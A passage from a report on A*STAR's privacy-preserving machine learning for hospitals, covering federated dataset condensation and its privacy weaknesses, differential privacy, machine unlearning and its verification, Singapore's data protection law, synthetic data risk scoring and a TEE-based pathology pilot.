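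FedAF also did worse with a larger network. On CIFAR10 at α = 0.02, its accuracy was 41.10% with ResNet18, compared with 65.15% with a small three-layer network. It still beat averaging, which fell to 26.48% with ResNet18. FedAF also needed less communication with ResNet18, with each client uploading 0.22 MB a round, compared with 42.65 MB for averaging. On CIFAR100 with the small network, FedAF uploaded more than averaging did because it had to send images for many more classes.

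These results are from 2024, and the table compares FedAF only with methods from 2022 or earlier, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether FedAF is still the best choice. Later papers still cite FedAF, including *High-Energy Concentration for Federated Learning in Frequency Domain* (2025) and *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026).

### Whether condensed images protect patients

FedAF sends no gradients, so an attacker cannot recover a record by the simple division that works on an update from a single patient. The condensed images may still reveal private information. Wang's (2024) conference slides list a reconstruction attack under the heading "Visual privacy and attack robustness" but give no success rate in their text, and neither the FedAF paper nor its supplement reports the test. The paper's privacy claim relies on *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022).

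Dong and colleagues argued that condensation protects privacy as a by-product. In their theory, which covers a simplified linear network, one record's influence is at most on the order of *m*/*n* when *n* real records are condensed into *m* synthetic ones. In their experiments, membership inference attacks, which try to guess whether a particular record was in the training data, did almost no better than chance.

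In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) argued that neither the experiments nor the theory supports this claim. Dong and colleagues had compared condensation with training on a random 1% of the images, and reported that an attacker had an advantage of 92.8% against the random sample, where 0% is guessing and 100% is certainty. But for the random sample they tested the attack only on the sampled images and an equal number of others, while they tested condensation on the whole dataset. On the whole dataset, the advantage against the random sample was 1.6%, which is not statistically different from the 1.06% for condensation. The theory assumes that training picks a model at random in a way that already guarantees differential privacy.

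Carlini and colleagues then built a worst case. They condensed two datasets that differed only in one class, which had one image in the first dataset and two in the second. From the trained model, they could tell the two datasets apart every time.

This bears directly on FedAF, since they attacked distribution matching, which provides the first term of FedAF's client loss. A hospital with one or two cases of a rare disease is also very close to their worst case. If it has only one scan of a disease, the average that the synthetic images start from is that scan. The first term of the loss is then already zero, so only the lightly weighted peer term can change the image, and the hospital could end up sending something close to the patient's real scan. It could avoid this by leaving out classes with few images, but those are often the ones it most needs other hospitals' help with.

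Secure aggregation cannot solve the problem, because it reveals only a total and FedAF's server needs the images themselves. Adding differential privacy to the condensation is more promising, and Zheng and Li propose two algorithms for doing so. They also call the link that Dong and colleagues drew between condensation and differential privacy "unfortunately problematic".

### FedPro: protecting the average

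A*STAR's other approach still averages the clients' models, but uses MPC to hide each client's parameters in the process. *FedPro* (2023) describes a platform that does this without a central server and lets organisations set up federated learning with little or no coding. A*STAR says the platform's "advanced" weighted average copes with skewed data, but gives no test results.

FedPro also selects clients according to their contribution, so that nobody can benefit without supplying data. Otherwise, a client could return the model it received unchanged and still get the finished one. But it is hard to measure contributions without undermining secure aggregation. The obvious way is to compare the combined model with and without a given client, but anyone who sees both versions can subtract one from the other and recover that client's update. The platform would have to calculate the score also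 under MPC and reveal only the score. A*STAR does not explain how FedPro measures contributions. A hospital with unusual patients might also score badly, even though its data may be the most useful to the others.

### Adding differential privacy to training

FedPro's list of features includes differential privacy, without an ε or any accuracy figures. The standard way to provide it in training is DP-SGD, which changes how the training program uses each record's gradient, the direction in which that record would move the model. It first shortens any gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*:

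g → g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

It then adds random noise in proportion to *C*. With *C* = 1, a typical patient's gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, while an unusual patient's gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1. No patient can then move the total by more than 1, and noise on that scale can hide whether any one patient took part. Clipping also helps explain why accuracy falls most for rare cases, since it cuts their gradients the most.

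Carlini and colleagues trained the same small network in this way on CIFAR10. It reached 77% accuracy with so little noise that ε exceeded 5,000, which is no real guarantee. At ε = 8 it reached 61%, which was still better than the 59% from the condensed images that Dong and colleagues used, and it came with a weak formal guarantee.

More recent evidence from outside A*STAR concerns language models. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 models by a popular method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction, the product of two matrices *B* and *A*. Noise in both matrices compounds, because

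(B + noise_B)(A + noise_A) = BA + B · noise_A + noise_B · A + noise_B · noise_A

and the last term grows quickly. Their system, FedASK, has clients train and add noise to *B* only. The server then works out new versions of both matrices from the combined result.

| Test | Method | No noise | ε = 6 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Federated averaging | 48.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
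| School mathematics (GSM8K) | FedASK | 50.0 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Federated averaging | 45.13 | 43.34 | 41.49 | 42.07 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | FedASK | 46.15 | 45.78 | 46.25 | 45.80 |

Even the better method lost more than half its score on mathematics at ε = 1. General knowledge scores hardly fell, probably because the model already had most of that knowledge before fine-tuning. The privacy protection thus seems to interfere mainly with learning from the private data, which is the purpose of the training. The guarantee also applies to each record separately, so a patient with twelve records in the data would have, in the worst case, a total ε of 12 instead of 1.

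### Why deletion is hard to check

Researchers judge methods for removing a patient's records against retraining without them, because a model cannot depend on records it never received. Training is partly random, so they compare the range of models that each procedure might produce. In the definition that Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, adopt, an unlearning procedure *U* must satisfy, for any set *B* of possible models,

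Pr[U ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ B] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Otherwise it is approximate.

Developers can't directly check whether a large model has unlearned a record, because that would mean retraining the model many times, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even once. They therefore rely on indirect signs, such as worse performance on the deleted records or a failed membership inference attack. These signs can mislead, because a model may still do well on a deleted record if it learned the same thing from similar ones, and unusually poor performance can reveal that the record was once in the training data.

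Federated learning makes checking harder still, since a hospital that asks for deletion usually sees only the finished model. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between correctness (the operator ran the agreed procedure) and completeness (the deleted data no longer influences the model). A cryptographic proof can establish correctness without revealing anyone's data, but it is slow for large models. A TEE can attest to the code with less computation, though most have too little memory for a large model. Neither method can show completeness if the agreed procedure is only approximate. Testing the new model comes closer to showing completeness, but a dishonest operator could fake the results.

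Fully removing a patient's scan from A*STAR's FedAF means restarting all the rounds. The patient's hospital could quickly make new synthetic images without the scan, but the scan has also affected the average logits that shaped every other hospital's images. A*STAR's FedPro offers "immutable" storage on a blockchain, which would complicate removal if it contained model updates. Nguyen and colleagues recommend putting only cryptographic fingerprints of updates on the chain and keeping the encrypted updates elsewhere.

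### WaterDrum: measuring what remains

In *WaterDrum*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025) propose a data-removal test for language models that needs no retrained model for comparison. Before training, each data owner slightly rewrites its texts to embed a statistical watermark detectable only with the owner's secret key. After the operator claims to have removed the texts, the owner prompts the model with them and checks the answers for the watermark. A model not trained on the watermarked texts should produce answers without the watermark.

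A*STAR played a limited part in this work. CFAR supported one of the ten authors, Xinyuan Niu, and another, Chuan-Sheng Foo, is based there. The project's main funding came from Singapore's National Research Foundation, and most of the authors are at the National University of Singapore.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 8,000 scientific abstracts from 20 subject categories, treating each category as one owner's data. They then retrained it without one category, so they knew the removal was perfect, and tested how well each measure distinguished retained texts from removed ones. In the table, 1 means that retained texts always scored higher than removed ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ROUGE compares the model's wording with the original text, and KnowMem is based on the model's answers to questions about that text.

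| Similar texts still in the training data | ROUGE | KnowMem | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.957 |
| Paraphrases | 0.960 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| None | 0.974 | 0.491 | 0.965 |

WaterDrum's advantage over ROUGE thus appears only when exact copies remain, but its advantage in measuring partial removal is much broader. Lu and colleagues retrained models with known fractions of the removed category put back. WaterDrum's score rose almost exactly in proportion to those fractions (R² between 0.963 and 0.991), while ROUGE's R² was at most 0.693. They then tried four approximate unlearning methods, and none came close to retraining. Two removed the category well but also erased much of the rest, while the other two preserved the rest but did not remove the category well.

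The watermark must be added before training, so WaterDrum cannot check existing models. Exact copies are also a problem. If two hospitals hold the same letter about a patient and one withdraws its copy, that hospital's watermark disappears and WaterDrum correctly reports a removal, but the model has still learned the letter from the other hospital. This result is enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its own copy is still in use, but not for a patient who wants the information removed.

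### HAMU: knowing when removal will do damage

Similar data also make removal harder. Training a model to do worse on one patient's scan tends to make it worse on similar scans that should be kept. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this difficulty and build an unlearning method, HAMU, around it. Four of the six authors list an A*STAR affiliation, at I²R, CFAR or both. I²R supported Jiangwei Chen, CFAR supported Niu, and the National Research Foundation again funded the project.

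Let *g*_r be the gradient of the loss on the data to keep and *g*_f the gradient on the data to forget. Their hardness measure is the dot product κ = *g*_r · *g*_f, which is large when the two point the same way. At each step, HAMU looks for the change in the model, Δ*w*, that solves

minimise g_r · Δw, subject to g_f · Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

In words, it does as little harm as possible to the retained data while raising the loss on the forgotten data by at least *Q*, without moving further than *R*. The solution depends on two thresholds:

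κ₁ = −Q‖g_r‖ / R and κ₂ = √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖² / R²)

Suppose both gradients have length 1, *R* is 1 and *Q* is 0.5. Then κ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, κ₁ is −0.5 (120 degrees) and κ₂ is about 0.87 (30 degrees). At 120 degrees or more, ordinary training on the retained data already causes enough forgetting. Between 120 and 30 degrees, HAMU mixes the two directions. Below 30 degrees, every step that causes enough forgetting also worsens performance on the retained data, so HAMU stops.

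Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making the images to forget increasingly similar to those to keep. Hardness rose with the degree of mixing, with a correlation of 0.994. When three quarters of the images to forget came from the general mix, only HAMU made substantial progress on one goal without hurting the other. When all of them did, even HAMU reduced performance on the retained data. The researchers had switched off its stopping rule for this test. On Llama-2-7B, hardness was 0.00040 when the two sets of text were dissimilar and 0.00061 when the retained set contained paraphrases. The version of HAMU described here improved both goals in both cases. One simpler method also did, but by less.

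These results mostly measure forgetting by how far the loss on the deleted data rises, the kind of indirect sign that Lu and colleagues criticise. A retrained model might still have a low loss on a deleted scan if it had learned from similar ones, so raising the loss does not always bring a model closer to the retrained one. HAMU may be more useful to a hospital for the warning it gives before any damage is done. Chen and colleagues had all the data in one place, but hospitals in a federated project would have to calculate both gradients jointly to get that warning.

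## Meeting Singapore's data protection law in guidance and pilot projects

A hospital in Singapore that joins such a project must comply with the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA). The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Act, has written guidance on synthetic data together with A*STAR.

### What the Act requires

Part 1 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) defines personal data as data from which an organisation can identify someone, either directly or with other information that it has or is likely to get. The same file can therefore be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Blood pressures labelled with case numbers are personal data for a hospital that can look up the numbers, but may not be for a researcher who cannot. After a person dies, only the Act's rules on disclosure and security still apply to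 their data, and only for ten years, which matters to hospitals with archives of old tissue samples.

The main duties are in sections 13 to 26 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*. An organisation generally needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose personal data, and must first explain the purpose. For example, a patient's consent to a blood test does not cover using their data to train a commercial model.

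Organisations have several alternatives to asking directly for consent. Under the Act, people consent to a purpose if they voluntarily provide data for it and it is reasonable that they would do so. An organisation can also announce its plans, give people a reasonable time to object and use the data of those who do not. It must first assess whether the plan is likely to harm them. ABLI and FPF's *ABLI FPF Consent Project Singapore Jurisdiction Report* (2022) also covers exceptions for "legitimate interests" and business improvement.

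Consent does not remove the other duties:

| Duty | What the Act requires | In a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate | A new research question may need a new notice to patients |
| Protection | Reasonable security arrangements | Encryption and TEEs help to meet this duty |
| Retention | Stop keeping the data, or break their link to individuals, once they serve no legal or business purpose | The partners need a plan for shared copies and keys when the study ends |
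| Overseas transfer | Protection abroad comparable to the Act's | A hospital must check this before it sends records to a foreign partner |

A contractor that processes personal data for another organisation under a written contract is a "data intermediary". Its only duties are to protect the data, limit how long it keeps the data, and meet some requirements after a data breach, while the organisation that hired it remains responsible for all the duties under the law.

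Patients can ask to see and correct their data, but these sections give them no right to erasure. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital must stop using the data unless the law allows it to continue without consent. It may still keep the record as long as it has a legal or business reason to. Neither rule mentions trained models, so it is unclear whether a withdrawal would require a hospital to apply machine unlearning or stop using a model.

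PDPC's July 2026 guidelines on generative AI set standards for handling access and correction requests after a developer has trained a model on someone's data, according to DPEX Network's *A Recap of Singapore's First Data Festival* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies that reuse customer data for training should also ask for consent with a notice specifically about AI. The guidelines may not apply to a hospital that trains an ordinary diagnostic classifier.

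Most of the Act's duties do not bind public agencies, which include ministries, government departments and any statutory body that the responsible minister has specified by official notice. A*STAR is a statutory body, so it is exempt only if such a notice names it. Even if A*STAR is exempt, the duties may still apply to a hospital that supplies it with data.

Parliament passed the Health Information Bill on 12 January 2026. The law will require every licensed healthcare provider to send key information to the National Electronic Health Record, including diagnoses, medications, test results and radiological images, according to gov.sg's *What is the Health Information Bill?* (2026). The Ministry of Health intends it to take effect from early 2027, according to Rahmat Lim's law firm briefing, *Health Information Bill passed*. The PDPA does not require consent where another law requires disclosure.

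The national record is mainly for treating patients, but Batam News Asia's *Healthcare reform Singapore mandates nationwide health data sharing under new law* (2026) reports that anonymised data from the record can also support research. Researchers might then use this one source to answer some questions that would otherwise need a joint computation between hospitals. However, the government's list does not include genomes or pathology slides, which feature in much of A*STAR's work.

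### The synthetic data guide

A*STAR's most direct contribution to official guidance is PDPC's *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*, which the two agencies developed together. PDPC issued it on 15 July 2024 and revised it on 20 July 2026. The guide's handbook covers tabular data and advises organisations to consult specialists about more complex data, such as images or free text.

Suppose a hospital wants to give outside researchers a synthetic version of its records on 10,000 heart patients. The guide's five steps would work like this:

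1. The hospital decides what the researchers need and how much risk it will accept.
2. It removes names and identity numbers, drops unnecessary columns and replaces exact values, such as ages, with ranges. It also removes outliers unless the research depends on them.
3. It sets aside 2,000 patients as a control group, fits a generator to the other 8,000 and produces synthetic patients. It then checks whether the synthetic records have realistic values and correlations, and whether a model trained on them performs about as well as one trained on real records.
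4. It simulates attacks on the synthetic records. If these succeed too often, it returns to step 3 with more noise or less detail.
5. It manages the remaining risk with access controls, contracts that forbid re-identification and regular reviews. It also protects the generator, from which an attacker might reconstruct real records.

For step 3, A*STAR contributed a method based on copulas, which model the relationships between variables separately from the distribution of each one. The program estimates the distribution of each column and the correlation between each pair of columns, then generates new patient records from the combined model. A single set of correlations can miss patterns that exist only in some groups, so the "conditional" version splits the patients by characteristics such as sex or age and repeats the process for each group.

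A*STAR recommends this method for moderately sized datasets, where it takes less computation than machine learning. But splitting the data means each estimate is based on fewer patients, and A*STAR's description of the method does not include adding noise to hide them. GovTech contributed a simpler copula method to the guide and also describes a variant with differential privacy.

### Measuring the risk of re-identification

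A*STAR's approach to step 4 uses Anonymeter, an open-source program that simulates attacks to single out a unique record, link records to another dataset or infer something a patient has not disclosed. Anonymeter runs each attack on the patients whose records trained the generator and again on the control group.

The control group is necessary because useful synthetic data reveal general patterns. If older patients with diabetes often have high blood pressure, an attacker can use that to guess about anyone, including people whose records the hospital never used. Only extra success against the training patients suggests that the generator has leaked something about them. If the attack succeeds against a share *t* of the training patients and *c* of the control group, the risk score is

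R = (t − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose an attacker uses the synthetic records to guess who has high blood pressure, and guesses correctly for 64% of the training patients and 60% of the control group. The score is then 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10. Anonymeter also tests guesses made without the synthetic data. If these did better than the attack, the test would be flawed, and a low score would not show that the data were safe.

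PDPC sets no limit, but mentions that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use 0.09 for anonymised clinical data. If the hospital adopted that limit, it would have to try again, perhaps with wider age bands. If this reduced the attacker's success against the training patients to 62%, the score would fall to 0.05.

The comparison with 0.09 is rough at best, and PDPC warns that the calculation for anonymised data is very different. For anonymised data, 0.09 is roughly the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11, whereas A*STAR's score measures an attacker's extra success across many patients. A*STAR's advice to choose the limit before generating any data is sound, since a hospital that chose it afterwards could justify almost any score.

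An average score is also a poor measure of the risk to unusual patients. PDPC gives the example of an 86-year-old man with diabetes at a community hospital. An attacker who knows that he is the hospital's only male diabetic over 80 finds a matching synthetic record and learns his income range. If the heart hospital tested its data on 1,000 training patients, exposing one more of them would raise *t* by 0.001 and the score by only 0.0025. GovTech's contribution to the guide handles this better by suggesting that the simulated attacks target people with rare characteristics.

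The 2026 revision added two case studies to the four in PDPC's *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) and reduced its three categories of privacy technology to two. It also cites research from 2025 to warn that checking only how closely synthetic records resemble real ones can underestimate the risk. At the same time, PDPC released a separate guide on federated learning, developed with partners including Nvidia.

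A*STAR's own case study is almost the same in both versions of the guide. A pharmaceutical company wanted to buy heart data from a research institute, which held them in a tightly regulated environment. A*STAR built a pipeline that made synthetic copies so the company could check the quality of the data before paying for the real records. The pipeline was thus useful in at least one transaction, but neither version gives its risk score, its accuracy or the names of the company and the institute.

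### The PET Sandbox

IMDA's PET Sandbox, which opened in July 2022, supports trials of synthetic data and other privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). IMDA's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Sandboxes* describes three kinds of help: introductions to suppliers, grants and regulatory support. IMDA's adoption guide draws on these trials. It comes with an online tool for finding similar projects and a checklist that runs from assessing suppliers to monitoring the finished system.

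PDPC's opinions on individual projects may be more useful to a hospital because they show how the regulator applies the Act. The first three opinions in the table come from IMDA's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies Adoption Guide*, and the last comes from IMDA's case study of a company that used a TEE to process its partners' data.

| Project | Method | PDPC's view |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok and an advertiser measure the effect of advertising | Differential privacy, HE and MPC | No disclosure of personal data, because there was no serious possibility of re-identification |
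| Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes more data available for analysis | A language model labels data for automatic anonymisation | Anonymised, if Grab removes direct and indirect identifiers and keeps its other safeguards |
| Kajima, a building owner, studies the people who use its building | Synthetic data | Kajima can create the data without consent if it needs identifiable data to improve its business and the use is reasonable |
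| A company processes its partners' data | TEE | The company is a data intermediary, so its partners do not need express consent to send it data |

None of the case studies that IMDA listed in January 2026 names A*STAR. A*STAR joined the sandbox later that year as the technology supplier for a project at Singapore General Hospital (SGH).

### Pathology slides in the cloud

This is the whole-slide image project that Benjamin Tan described in 2026. A slide image typically measures 80,000 by 60,000 pixels. According to *Privacy-Enhancing AI-based Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2025), an A*STAR conference abstract, hospitals usually analyse slides on computers with no network connection, and staff carry each file to the computer. The computer then takes about 7 minutes to cut the image into patches and 20 minutes to run the model. At that rate, the daily target of 50 cases would take 22.5 hours,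 excluding the time to copy files.

A*STAR's system, PENGUIN, moves the model to a TEE in the cloud. IMDA's *Secure AI Inferencing*, the sandbox case study, describes the process:

1. SGH removes the patient's name and other details from the image but keeps a file name that contains the case number. It then cuts the image into patches.
2. A program at SGH, the Encryptor, requests remote attestation from the program in the TEE, the Analyser, which returns a signed report and a public key. The report contains a fingerprint of the key, so an attacker cannot substitute a different one.
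3. The Encryptor checks both, encrypts the patches with a data key and encrypts the data key with the Analyser's public key. It sends both to the cloud.
4. The Analyser decrypts the patches inside the TEE and runs the model. It returns encrypted probabilities for diagnostic features and an image showing the 50 patches that most strongly suggest each condition.
5. The Encryptor decrypts the results, and staff use the case number to match them to the patient.

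According to the abstract's estimate, ten TEEs working in parallel would reduce the effective time per case to minutes and comfortably exceed the target. Each slide would still take around 20 minutes to analyse, so a doctor would not receive an individual result any sooner, but the ten TEEs would finish one slide every two minutes on average. Cutting the images at the hospital could then become the slowest step, although 50 cases at 7 minutes each would still take less than six hours.

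In SGH's trial, using a TEE made the analysis about 10% slower. One Encryptor and one Analyser cost about SGD 4,000 a month. If each analysis takes 22 minutes, one Analyser could handle 50 cases in a little over 18 hours, at roughly SGD 2.70 a case. SGH concluded that the extra capacity was worth the cost. IMDA, which helped fund the research, does not report how many slides the trial included or how accurate the diagnoses were.

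The case study describes the project as a proof of concept, and SGH was still deciding whether to expand it. This is a better guide to the project's status than DPEX Network's description of it as "operational".

### Who disclosed data, and who received them

SGH asked PDPC whether the patches were personal data and whether uploading them counted as disclosure. PDPC answered in its practical guidance, *Applicability of PDPA Data Protection Provisions*, published on 7 July 2026.

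PDPC considered each organisation separately. SGH could use the case number in the file name to find the patient, so the patches were personal data for SGH and uploading them was a disclosure. A*STAR and BDH, which hosts the cloud environment, could not decrypt the patches or connect a case number to a patient. PDPC therefore decided that neither of them collected, used or disclosed personal data.

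This conclusion holds only if A*STAR gives up remote access to the Analyser after installation, only SGH-approved code runs there, and neither A*STAR nor BDH can access the decryption keys. If a change allowed either of them to identify patients, that organisation would have to tell SGH promptly so that the parties could reassess the case.

DPEX Network attributes the disclosure to SGH's need to link the results to patients. That need explains why SGH kept the case number, but PDPC's reason was that SGH could use the number to identify people. Replacing the number with a random code would probably not have helped, because SGH would still have needed a list linking the codes to patients.

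The outcome seems odd, since SGH disclosed personal data that was not personal data to anyone who received it. It follows from the Act's definition of personal data, which depends on what each organisation can find out. But it is hard to reconcile with the TikTok opinion, in which PDPC found no disclosure because re-identification was so unlikely, even though TikTok could presumably identify its own users too. IMDA gives only a short summary of the TikTok case, and the full details may explain the difference. PDPC also did not treat A*STAR as a data intermediary, although it had treated the company in the earlier TEE project as one. For now, a hospital planning a similar project should follow the SGH opinion and treat the upload as a disclosure.

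SGH must therefore have consent or another legal basis for the upload. If the model helps diagnose the patient who provided the sample, the Act may treat that patient as having consented. Training a new model on the same slides would serve a different purpose and might need separate consent.

PDPC praised the TEE as good technical practice but did not consider it enough protection on its own. It recommended that no single administrator control both the TEE and the keys, that SGH receive attestation evidence it can check independently, and that regular security tests include side-channel attacks. It also advised encrypting the stored model weights instead of leaving them in plain text. SGH remains responsible for the data inside the TEE, even though its suppliers cannot see them.
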